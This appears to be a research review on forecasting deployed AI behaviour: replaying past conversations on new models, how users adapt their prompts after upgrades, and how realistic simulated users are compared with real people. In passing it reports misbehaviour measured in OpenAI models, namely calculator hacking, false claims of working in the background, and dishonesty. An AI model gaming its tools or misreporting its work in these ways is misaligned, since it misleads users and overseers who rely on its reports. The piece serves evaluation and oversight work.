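In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August report on updated models, one model did significantly worse than its predecessor on self-harm in tests with simulated users. In experiments with real users, however, the company saw no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It says it is investigating the disparity.

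### Three weeks of ordinary ChatGPT use

The figure of 2.5 times comes from a fairly calm period. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 date from days 7 to 21 after its release. By then, users had had time to notice that it no longer needed some of their old instructions, but less time to build new routines around it. Ilse hands over her accounts on the last day of the month, which falls outside the window of 12 to 26 March. If users take months to trust a model with larger jobs, a check that ends after three weeks will underestimate how much they change.

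Williams and colleagues mostly studied people chatting with ChatGPT, which left out much of the use where new kinds of work seem most likely to appear. Besides conversations with attached files, they excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, Codex sessions (apart from the separate replay of employees' work), and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

The replay also simulated only one reply per conversation, while the outcomes include conversations in which GPT-5.4 and its users had been responding to each other for many turns. If these exchanges changed the rate of misbehaviour, the measured error includes that effect. The study can show that such a forecast was wrong, but it doesn't give the developer a way to predict how the conversation would have gone.

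Most importantly, the study did not include a release that suddenly let users do something very different, which is why the researchers warned about "step-changes in model affordances". In terms of the error formula, the study mainly tested how much the familiar contexts shifted. If GPT-5.4 had arrived with access to users' mailboxes, the failure rate in wholly new uses could have mattered much more, and we can't estimate that rate from these results.

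### Replaying conversations from 2023 and 2024

Williams and colleagues also ran the replay on much older conversations. They took 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies. If forecasts depend heavily on up-to-date requests, the forecasts based on WildChat should have been far off.

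Forecasts based on WildChat conversations, which were about two years old and came from a different group of people, were somewhat less accurate than those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. Their mean error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75, an increase of roughly 40%. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

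In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed WildChat with five OpenAI models. Six of the categories they examined, including false claims to be working in the background, are closely tied to tools and longer tasks. The average error in these six was about 37 times as large as in the others. A few extreme misses could dominate this raw average, but a more robust measure also showed significantly larger errors. WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

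Old requests can remain useful for a surprisingly long time when forecasting ordinary chat. People still ask for the same sorts of letters and explanations, and a model that tends to conceal its uncertainty will probably do so whichever year the question comes from. Replaying WildChat messages produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although users had written those messages more than a year before the model existed. The method fails where people have started giving models different kinds of tasks.

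The comparison doesn't cleanly measure how quickly requests go out of date, because WildChat's volunteers probably differed from typical ChatGPT users even in 2023, and their conversations contain replies from much weaker models. A cleaner test would replay ChatGPT conversations from one, three, six and twelve months before a release and plot how the error grows with the age of the conversations.

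### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI published its next replay forecasts in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). It made them by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, and warned that the method was "still experimental" and sometimes showed significant bias. By July, OpenAI had changed its replay process so much that it considered it infeasible to compare the forecasts fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates.

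The published harassment forecast was about 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship model, in July. The process changed in between, so nobody can tell from these two numbers whether harassment became rarer. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the greater attention to real use but complains that many of OpenAI's measurements are incompatible with those in its earlier reports.

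The July report contains forecasts that OpenAI can check later. OpenAI expects GPT-5.6 Sol to produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It found no calculator hacking in the replay. It compared replays of the new and old models to reduce the effect of any steady bias.

The test environment also seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for dishonesty and similar faults. This check uses the same users' conversations on both sides, so it doesn't measure how requests change after a release. As of the July report, GPT-5.4 was the only model for which OpenAI had published both a blind forecast and the outcome, and the estimate of a factor of 2.5 for changed prefixes comes from that one release.

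## Measuring how users change when a model improves

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could not separate users adapting from a change in who the users were. Randomly assigning people to models avoids this problem. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) did this with image generators in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. Their preprint describes one experiment, and the later version in *Information Systems Research* adds a second, for a total of 3,750 participants.

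### Splitting the gain from a better model

The researchers gave each participant DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote every prompt. Participants did not know which they had. In December 2023, 1,893 people tried to copy a picture as exactly as they could. In the summer of 2025, another 1,857 designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont family brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. Everyone was paid $4 and had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. The top-performing fifth earned another $8. The models had no memory of earlier prompts, so each prompt had to be complete in itself.

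In both tasks, people using plain DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24% longer than people using DALL-E 2. They were also more likely to refine their last prompt than to start again. In the copying task, the difference in length grew from one attempt to the next, which suggests that people were learning from the pictures how much detail the model could use.

To find out how much this mattered, Jahani and colleagues replayed the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. Let Q(model, prompts) be the average quality of the pictures that a model makes from a set of prompts. The total gain from the upgrade is Q(new, new) − Q(old, old), and it has two parts:

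Model effect = Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)

Prompting effect = Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)

The model effect is the gain from giving unchanged prompts to the better model. The prompting effect is the further gain from prompts that people wrote while using the better model. A replay measures only Q(new, old), the quality of the new model's responses to old prompts, so it misses the prompting effect. In a forecast of quality, this missed gain is the prefix-distribution error.

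| Task | Total gain | Model effect | Prompting effect | Prompting effect as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a picture | 0.0164 | 0.0084 | 0.0079 | 48% |
| Designing a logo | 0.8075 | 0.748 | 0.0577 | 7% |

Only the shares are comparable between the tasks, because the researchers scored each task differently. For copying, they used a neural network to score how closely each picture resembled the original. For logos, they had a small language model choose between two designs nearly 21 million times, then calculated each logo's strength from its wins and losses.

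A developer who replayed prompts written for DALL-E 2 before releasing DALL-E 3 would have predicted about half of the improvement in copying images and nearly all of the improvement in designing logos. Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the tasks. When there is a picture to match, every correct detail in the prompt can bring the result closer if the model can follow it. DALL-E 2 apparently could not follow the added details, since the prompts written for DALL-E 3 brought no detectable benefit when the researchers ran them on the older model. A logo has no single right answer, so a longer description may lead to a different logo that is about as good.

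The prompts grew by the same proportion in both tasks, so a developer can't judge the error in a forecast just by measuring how much users' wording has changed. The developer also has to know how strongly the outcome depends on the wording. For a safety forecast, that means knowing how strongly failures depend on it, and neither experiment counted failures.

The figure of one half is also rough. A calculation from the published significance test suggests that the prompting effect could plausibly account for about 10% to 65% of the gain in copying, and for between none and about 15% of the gain in logos. People who cite only the preprint may miss the logo result.

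Random assignment rules out a change in the mix of users as the explanation. But the researchers compared people who used different models, and nobody went through an upgrade. Unlike Ilse, none of them had a year of habits to unlearn.

### Midjourney users before and after an upgrade

In *Learning to Prompt*, Lin (2025) studied how people's prompts changed when Midjourney upgraded its model. Midjourney is a commercial image generator that many customers use in a public chat channel, where anyone can read their prompts. Lin followed 500 randomly chosen customers who had written at least 50 prompts for each of four successive versions, and compared each person's last 50 prompts before the release of version 4 in November 2022 with their first 50 after it.

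The average prompt grew from 19.6 words to about 23. Around two thirds of the extra words carried content. The rest were small words such as "a" and "the", because version 4 understood ordinary sentences and people no longer had to write lists of keywords. People mentioned colours and camera settings more often because the new version could act on them, and used words such as "realistic" and "detailed" less because its pictures already had those qualities.

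Ilse's shorter letters are an example of people dropping words. An upgrade makes some instructions unnecessary and others worth writing for the first time, so prompts can become longer or shorter depending on which effect is larger. Measuring only their average length would miss much of this change.

Lin also swapped prompts between versions. The study took the final prompts from 1,000 sessions with version 3 and 1,000 with version 4, paired the most similar ones, and ran all of them on both versions. GPT-4o described the pictures, and another model turned the descriptions into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. If the whole shift from the old pictures to the new ones counts as 100%, changing only the prompts produced 73% of it and changing only the model produced 20%. The remaining 7% came from the combination. (A sentence in the introduction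 credits the 73% to the AI by mistake.)

The 73% does not measure adaptation alone, so this result does not establish that a replay would have captured only a fifth of the change. The two prompts in a pair can be quite different requests. One pair matches "supernova, 8k" with a much longer prompt about "ethereal celestial cosmic space". Such requests would produce different pictures even if nobody had adapted, and the method would attribute the difference to the prompts. The method also measures what the pictures show, not how good they are. The changes in wording within each person's prompts are better evidence of adaptation.

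Lin also found that in longer sessions, users changed their prompts more from one to the next with versions 4 to 6 than with version 3. If a developer replays an old session on a new model, the prompts still change by the smaller amounts that suited the old model. Using landscape pictures, Lin fitted a model of how people search for a good prompt. Lin estimated that if people could not react to the pictures along the way, they would need about four times as many prompts to reach the same final one. The estimate depends on the search model's assumptions, but it suggests that later prompts in a session depend heavily on earlier outputs.

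### Stable habits among chat users

In ordinary chat, individuals seem to change much less. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chat assistant, from April to September 2024. They followed 11,905 people who had not appeared in the previous three months and so were probably new. For comparison, they randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations from each day.

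Between the first ten days and the last ten, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations in the daily samples, while requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. One possible explanation is that people were learning to do more with the assistant.

Hicke and Tomlinson compared the first and last quarters of each Copilot user's active days. Sentences became 6 to 10% longer, and conversations that completed the user's task became at most 2% more common. Both changes were about three times as large across the whole population, and most of the difference came from new users. Among people who used Copilot on only one to four days, those who started later already behaved differently from those who had started earlier.

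The most active users also wrote more complex messages and brought more professional work, but they had done so from the beginning. These differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individual users. Someone comparing new users with experienced ones would therefore have mistaken nearly all of the difference for learning.

This evidence of stability has limits. The researchers acknowledge that if Ilse moves towards tax questions while someone else moves away from them, the average stays the same even though both have changed. They also did not design the study around a model upgrade. By Lucas's argument, a habit that persists while the product stays much the same may change when the product improves.

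Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the wording of requests in about 140,000 chats by 7,955 people from the public WildChat collection. They separated the task in each opening message from the words around it, such as "can you" or "I need". Within about five chats, the average person had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. New kinds of task kept appearing at a steady rate of roughly two for every three chats.

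People's early wording predicted their later wording well. Those who wrote "please" in their first five chats used it in 29% of their later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. The link remained when the researchers accounted for stable differences between individuals, such as how polite they are.

WildChat offered GPT-3.5 first and added GPT-4 about six months later, which gave Zhu and colleagues a small natural experiment with 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then chose to try GPT-4. Each person's last few GPT-3.5 chats were worded very similarly. Their first GPT-4 chats differed from those chats about as much as a beginner's early chats differ from each other. The researchers conclude that a new model may prompt users to explore again.

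They may be right, but the measurement also fits other explanations. Someone who replaced one fixed phrase with another would show the same jump without exploring. People may also have turned to GPT-4 because they had a different kind of task, and Zhu and colleagues found that wording varies with the task, most of all when people want emotional support. It would help to know how much wording changed over the same weeks among people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

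### Old and new prompts from different people

Several researchers have compared prompts from different periods without tracking individual users over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how much a model's performance drops when its training prompts no longer match what users send. They trained small open models on one set of WildChat prompts, with the answers that OpenAI's models had given, and tested them on prompts from a later period, another group of users or another place. In each test, GPT-4o chose between the model's answer and one from the same base model trained on prompts that matched the test.

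On average, the model with mismatched training lost 73% of these contests. Even an equally good model would lose up to half, so this figure does not mean that quality fell by 73%. The effect of time alone could be fairly modest. In one example, a model trained on the first four months of data and tested on prompts from month 7 lost 53% of the contests, tied 15% and won about 30%.

Who wrote the prompts seems to have mattered more. When the training and test prompts came from different groups of users, divided by when they joined and how much they wrote, the mismatched model lost 88% of the time. On a scale where 1 means two sets of text are alike and values near 0 mean they are very different, prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and prompts from different places averaged 0.05.

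This fits what Hicke and Tomlinson found in Copilot, but they also give a reason for caution about WildChat. Its users resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and some of its traffic looks like software repeatedly sending the same template. The contests measure the value of fresh training data, whereas in a replay only the test prompts are old. A developer therefore can't use these loss rates to estimate the error in its forecast.

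In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Language models labelled the messages, and the researchers checked the labels. The largest change was that more people left the action they wanted implicit, for example by pasting a song's lyrics without writing "Translate the song". The share of such messages rose by 14.9 percentage points. Polite phrases also became rarer.

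Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. But the two samples are of different people, two years apart, and those who shared conversations in 2023 may have been unusual. The 2025 sample also contains more messages from the middle of a conversation, where people can leave more unsaid. The share of such messages rose by only 4.5 points, though, so this could account for at most 4.5 of the 14.9 points.

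### Why the results differ

People adapted within minutes in the experiments, while Copilot's users hardly changed in six months. This is surely partly because Jahani and colleagues paid people to make ten attempts at the same task and offered a bonus for the best result. Most people otherwise stop when the answer is good enough. Even among Lin's committed Midjourney customers, the median session contained a single prompt.

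The gap is also smaller than it looks. Prompts were 24% longer with DALL-E 3 and about 17% longer after Midjourney's upgrade, while sentences in Copilot grew by 6 to 10% over a period not tied to any particular upgrade. These are all changes in wording, which a person could make in the first week with a new model and then keep for months. A study that averages over six months would mostly measure the period after that adjustment.

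Different ways of counting may explain why Zhu and colleagues and Hicke and Tomlinson also seem to disagree about tasks. The number of tasks kept growing in WildChat, where Zhu and colleagues counted a request as new if its text differed enough from everything the person had asked before. Hicke and Tomlinson, who sorted requests into nine broad purposes and thirty subjects, found that Copilot users covered 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Someone who asks for a soup recipe one day and a lasagne recipe the next could add to the first count without adding to the second.

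None of these studies measures whether an upgrade changes what people use a model for. Jahani and colleagues assigned the task, Lin's customers could only make pictures, and the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 was about wording. From the evidence so far, a developer can't estimate how many users like Ilse will start bringing tax questions to a new model because it answers them better, or how soon they will start.

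For now, new users who arrive after a release are probably a bigger concern for a developer replaying ordinary chats than existing users changing what they use the model for. Existing users are likely to change how they word their prompts sooner than they change their purposes. Where success depends on precise instructions, as in copying a picture, replaying old prompts may considerably underestimate how well the new model performs.

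### Following the same people

A developer that can link conversations to accounts can separate adaptation by users from a change in who uses the model. In a hypothetical example, tax questions rise from 20% to 32% of messages after a release, and every user sends the same number of messages.

| Group | Users | Tax share before | Tax share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 200 | 28% | none |
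| People who stay | 800 | 18% | 21% |
| People who arrive | 400 | none | 54% |

The average falls from 20% to 18% when some users leave. The people who stay then raise it to 21%, and the newcomers, many of them bookkeepers, raise it to 32%. Only 3 points of the net 12-point rise come from people changing what they ask. A developer who saw only the totals might conclude that the rise came mainly from existing users becoming more willing to trust the model with their taxes.

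A tax deadline in the same month could explain even those 3 points. The best remedy is to leave a random group of existing users on the old model for a while. If their share of tax questions rises by 2 points over the same period, the new model accounts for only about 1 point of the 3-point rise among the others. The groups should have little contact, since people copy each other's prompts. Midjourney's customers could read one another's prompts in the public channel, and some compiled lists of the words that each version responded to.

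The users who stay also differ from those who start. Lin sampled only users with at least 50 prompts in each of four versions, which excluded everyone who had given up on Midjourney in between. Zhu and colleagues found that WildChat users who varied their wording more in their first few chats went on to use the service for longer. This could bias a result in either direction. If people who cannot get used to a new model leave, the remaining users will seem more adaptable than users in general. But the users who change quickest may also be the first to move to a competitor. A developer should therefore report how many people left and what they had been doing beforehand.

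Tracking how users change requires a reliable way to identify them. Copilot's data used account logins and cookies, whereas WildChat researchers rely on hashed IP addresses. Someone who gets a new address looks like one person leaving and another arriving, which makes adaptation look like a change in the mix of users. When several people in an office share an address, their different habits can look like one person changing over time.

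Product changes are harder to account for because they often arrive with a new model. Midjourney's version 4 doubled the width and height of its standard pictures, so people had less reason to enlarge them. A fall in enlargements would therefore not show that people had adapted to a more capable model. Similarly, people can leave out background information once an assistant remembers earlier conversations, even if the underlying model is the same.

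GPT-4 rewrote one group's prompts, as it did by default for developers who used DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface. In the copying task, this removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2, apparently because GPT-4 added details that were not in the picture. It made no significant difference to the logos. Jahani and colleagues could measure this only because they gave some participants the feature and withheld it from others. A developer that releases a model and a feature to everyone on the same day will have trouble telling their effects apart.

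### Delegating more with experience

Ilse's largest change was to hand over the month's accounts and go home. The studies above provide little evidence about this kind of change because they cover pictures and chats, where a person sees each result before asking for the next. People who use an agent, a model that carries out a job over many steps, also decide how closely to supervise it. A developer can record how often users let the agent act without approval, how often they interrupt it, and how large a job they give it.

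Comparing experienced users with beginners is a poor way to find out whether people supervise less as they gain experience, though they may well do so. Hicke and Tomlinson point out that individual users have not necessarily changed just because groups of users differ, as they do in an Anthropic report by Massenkoff and colleagues that compares people by time since sign-up.

Survivorship alone could make users appear to grow more trusting. Suppose that 100 people start using an agent, and that 60 of them approve every action while 40 let it act alone. After a year, 40 of the careful users have found the approvals tedious and left. The share who let the agent act alone has risen from 40% to 67%, although no one has become more trusting. If the developer instead compares the 60 remaining users with their own earlier behavior, it will see no change.

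An agent may run unattended for longer because the user trusts it more, because the job is bigger, or because the software is slower. A new button that approves everything at once would immediately increase unattended work, even if users' trust stayed the same. To isolate the effect of experience, a developer would have to compare how the same person supervises similar jobs over several months, with the same model and controls. To isolate the effect of an upgrade, it would need a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old model.

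Delegation also matters to a safety forecast even when the model's failure rate stays the same. Suppose the agent writes a wrong payment reminder in 10 of every 1,000 cases. Ilse reads each message before it goes out and catches 8 of the wrong ones, so 2 reach customers. Once she lets the agent send reminders by itself, all 10 do. A replay that grades only the agent's messages will count 10 errors either way.

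## Building simulated users and testing them against people

Before a release, a developer cannot observe real people getting used to the candidate model, but it can observe simulated users. How closely they resemble real people depends on how the developer builds them.

### The parts of a simulated user

A simulated user needs a goal, a background, a manner, a memory and a rule for when to stop. The table gives an example of each for a simulated Ilse.

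| Part | Example | What it takes from the past |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A letter about a late payment | Tasks people gave the old model, or tasks the developer thought of |
| Background | Knows the invoices, knows little tax law | What people told the old model about themselves |
| Manner | Short lines, no greeting | How people wrote to a model that needed more explanation |
| Memory | This conversation only | Nothing, so the user has no habits and no trust |
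| Stopping rule | A usable letter, or two bad ones | How much patience people had with the old model's mistakes |

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) contains typical instructions for a simulated user. The instructions include a task and an answer that would satisfy the user, and they tell the model to reveal information gradually, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. The researchers had a large model follow these instructions, then trained a much smaller model on its output. A developer who hears that a simulator learned from user messages should therefore ask whether people or a model wrote them.

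Instructions about a simulated user's manner can cover many traits. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lists the emotions people express, the personal facts they disclose, how much they know about the subject, and the length, complexity and errors of their messages. Believable values for all of these are hard to invent, so many researchers take them from logs.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) build a simulated user's profile from a real session in which someone worked with an AI agent on, for example, a web app or a game. The profile records what the person wanted to make, their constraints and preferences, their persona and what would make them stop. The simulated user opens with the person's real first message and files. Before each later message, it sees the profile, the conversation so far and the current state of the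 work. It stops when it is satisfied or gives up, and after 30 messages at the latest.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) concentrate on background and manner. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat. GPT-4o read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, with examples from that person's messages. This method can only draw on people who appear in the logs. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) instead describes a method that learns how users vary and generates new profiles from the same distribution. A new profile could combine traits that no recorded person had together, but the distribution still comes from past users.

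A developer that trains a simulator on recorded human messages doesn't have to describe the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with such a simulator did better on a test built from WildChat conversations than assistants trained with models role-playing as users. But this kind of simulator depends the most on past behaviour, because it learns people's goals, reactions and patience from their conversations with older assistants.

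### Comparisons with people

Two research teams have run τ-bench (tau-bench), a widely used test of AI agents, with people in place of its simulated customers. In the test, a customer asks an agent to do something, such as change an order or a flight booking, and software then checks whether the agent left the database in the right state.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updates the simulator between two releases of an agent could easily mistake this difference of nearly 9 percentage points for an improvement in the agent.

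They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen these tasks to cover six levels of difficulty evenly, from those in which the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to those in which it had always succeeded, so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The average with American participants was similar, at 45.2%, but the rates at each level differed by an average of 15.1 points. Where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, its success rate with people was 39.0%.

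Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers picked them. They ran each task five times, and an agent that succeeds one time in five will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, because they all did tasks from the same pool. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate is based on only 22 participants. With young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the agent succeeded between 43.5% and 46.2% of the time, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

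The same simulated customer was about right on average for one group and about 11 points too optimistic for another. If a release brings in new groups of users, the simulator's error may change even if the simulator and the agent stay the same.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, with 451 people, 165 airline and retail tasks and 31 simulators. ("Sim2Real" is a term from robotics for the gap between simulation and reality.) Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models used as simulators made the agent look better than it did with people.

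The simulated customers were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might ask only for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators more often politely tried another approach. An agent tested on these simulated customers therefore rarely has to handle vague or impatient messages.

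Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined several measures of behaviour, task success and feedback into a score from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group of participants with another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Generally more capable models were not reliably better at simulating people.

In both studies, the human customers were also playing a part. The researchers told them what to buy, return or book, so the comparison covers how people pursue a goal and gives little evidence about which goals they would choose. The success rates also depend on software whose judgments people often disagreed with. In the larger study, participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures.

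### What makes simulated users more realistic

The most encouraging results come from simulators given information about real people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) simulated individual shoppers who had used Amazon's assistant Rufus. The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the real ones and mostly made the same decisions about whether to buy. Their F1 score, which penalizes both missed and falsely predicted purchases, was 0.9 out of 1.

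Predicting each step is much harder. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions and asked models to predict the shopper's next action, such as a search or a click on a particular product. With prompting alone, the best model was right 11.86% of the time. The test is hard because a page can have many links that a person might plausibly click.

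Training on real sessions raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 4.25% to 16.67%. The researchers also had Claude write a plausible reason for every action, such as wanting comfortable clothes as the reason for clicking on well-reviewed items. Adding these invented reasons to the training raised accuracy only slightly, to 17.26%, but improved the F1 score for predicting purchases more, from 0.27 to 0.34. That score isn't comparable with the one for Rufus, because F1 depends on how common purchases are, and only 14% of these sessions ended in one.

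Zhu, Tan and colleagues tested their profiles on 600 WildChat conversations. A simulated user received the original person's goal, either alone or with that person's profile, and talked to GPT-4o. A judge then compared the new conversation with the real one on five aspects of behaviour. Profiles raised the average match rate across the five aspects from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time with or without a profile. For the other four aspects, which concern personality, style, sharing information and pacing, the average rose from about 7% to 33%.

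GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both sides of the conversation and judged the result, so it would be useful to know whether people agree with its verdicts. The profiles also made τ-bench's simulated customers more demanding on average, since the agent's success rate fell by about 3 points. But the rate rose when some models played the customer, and Zhu, Tan and colleagues did not test the same agent with people to find out which rate was closer to reality.

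More detailed instructions can also make a simulator worse. A model told to be an angry customer may write stage directions such as "sniffling". When Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike persona for GPT-5-mini, some habits became more human but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models that other researchers had trained specifically to imitate people did not match human behavior either.

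The measures of realism are also flawed. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues damaged simulated users in ten ways, for instance by changing their goal, making them stop early or telling them to approve broken work. Three existing sets of tests detected only five or six of the ten faults, and the combined scores even favoured simulated users that approved broken work. The researchers' new tests detected all ten, but they were designed in response to these failures and could still miss other faults.

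In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, one simulator came closest to a reference ranking of the agents, and a different one behaved most like the original users. A developer therefore has to know whether it needs a simulator to compare models or to imitate people. Forecasting future use has different requirements from either.

### Why a good match with today's users is not enough

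Suppose a developer builds two simulators of Ilse. The first asks a tax question in one conversation out of ten, as she did in the logs. The second asks one whenever Ilse would expect the answer to save her time, which with the old model also happens in one conversation out of ten. Both match the logs. When the candidate model answers tax questions well, the first simulator still asks them in a tenth of its conversations, while the second might ask them in half. The developer can't determine which simulator is right from conversations with the old model, however many there are, and this is a form of the problem Lucas identified in economic models.

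*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a common way of building simulators produces the first kind. Its example is an assistant that recommends one of two items. People buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a purchase. The developer labels each conversation with its outcome, trains a simulator to behave like a user with that label, and then runs it with half of the simulated users labelled as buyers.

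If a better assistant always recommends the good item, real people would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated users would still buy 50% of the time because their labels contain the old assistant's mistakes. A label such as "easily frustrated" can cause the same problem if the person was frustrated only because the old assistant was unhelpful.

Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest three remedies. The developer can restrict labels to things that were true before the conversation, such as the user's patience. The developer can also have the simulator update the user's mood and intentions at each turn, using only what has happened so far. Finally, the developer can show the simulator the new assistant's instructions.

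Researchers tested these ideas with people shopping for shoes with assistants that had different styles. They trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants, then compared the simulators' conversations with people's conversations with four other assistants. With one of the four, which was extremely terse, people wrote 11.7 words per message, and 11.9% of their conversations had a negative tone. A standard simulator wrote 25.4 words per message, and 26.8% of its conversations were negative. A simulator that updated its state and knew the assistant's instructions wrote 11.8 words per message, and 12.2% of its conversations were negative.

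This is good evidence that a simulator can predict how people react to an assistant that is new to it. It is the closest published result to a test across a model release, but the new assistants differed from the old ones in style rather than ability, and the task was still buying shoes. The instructions that make an assistant terse are also easy to write down and give to a simulator, but there are no such instructions for how often a model will get sales tax wrong.

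### A test before and after a release

To test whether a simulator can forecast future use, a developer would have to freeze it before a release, record its forecast and compare that with what people do afterwards. The language model inside the simulator must also date from before the release, or its training data may include accounts of how people used the new model.

Suppose that 50% of conversations before the release are about writing, 30% are about coding and 20% ask for advice. The simulator forecasts shares of 44%, 33% and 23% with the new model. After the release, the real shares are 40%, 35% and 25%.

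The developer can measure how far apart two sets of shares are by adding up the differences and dividing by two. The result is the percentage of conversations that would have to move to another category to turn one set into the other. The shares before and after the release are (10 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 10 points apart. The forecast and the real shares are (4 + 2 + 2) / 2 = 4 points apart. The simulator therefore recovered 6 of the 10 points, or 60% of the shift. A forecast of no change would have recovered none of it, and a forecast in the wrong direction would have scored below zero.

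The developer should also know how much these shares vary in weeks without a release. If they often move by 4 points, a remaining error of 4 points is unremarkable, but some of the 10-point shift may also be unrelated to the new model.

Suppose somebody then reads a sample of the conversations labeled as writing and finds that in many of them, people are giving the model their monthly accounts to do. The software counted these as writing because the model emails late payers. Adding a fourth category for accounts gives the following figures.

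| | Writing | Coding | Advice | Handing over accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Forecast | 44% | 33% | 23% | 0% |
| After, with three categories | 40% | 35% | 25% | not counted |
| After, with four categories | 32% | 35% | 25% | 8% |

The shift is now (18 + 5 + 5 + 8) / 2 = 18 points, and the forecast is (12 + 2 + 2 + 8) / 2 = 12 points from the real shares, so the same forecast recovers a third of the shift instead of 60%. Part of the first score came from predicting how much writing would remain, even though some of that writing was a use the forecast had missed entirely. A developer should therefore report the score with the categories fixed in advance, and again after people have read a sample and added the missing ones.

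Most of the simulators described so far could not be tested this way, because the developer gives each simulated user its goal. If half of the users receive writing tasks, about half of the conversations will be about writing, regardless of what the new model can do. To forecast the share of conversations about each kind of task, the developer would have to give each simulated user a week's work and ways to do it without the assistant, then let the user decide what to bring to the assistant. A simulated Ilse, for example, could do her accounts by hand, pay a bookkeeper or ask the model.

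Nobody appears to have published such a test across a model release. OpenAI reported later outcomes alongside its replay forecasts for GPT-5.4, but those forecasts use recorded messages and predict the model's faults, not people's requests. A company with a frozen simulator and old usage statistics could run the test at its next release fairly cheaply. It would need to repeat the test over several releases before trusting the score, since a simulator that always predicts more coding will score well whenever coding grows.

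### Simulated users that learn over several sessions

Ilse decides what to bring to the assistant based on what she thinks it can do, which she learns over weeks. A simulated user that starts every conversation with an empty memory can't learn this way. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' method, a user's state changes from turn to turn within one conversation. A developer could extend this by saving the state at the end of each conversation and loading it at the start of the next. The saved state might record which tasks the user has tried, how they went, how much of the assistant's work she now checks and what she plans to try next.

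The developer also needs a rule for how experience changes the user's choices. A simple rule, with invented numbers, is that Ilse relies on the assistant for tax only if it has answered more than 50% of her tax questions correctly. The old model answered 4 out of 10 correctly. The new one is right 90% of the time, but Ilse doesn't know that.

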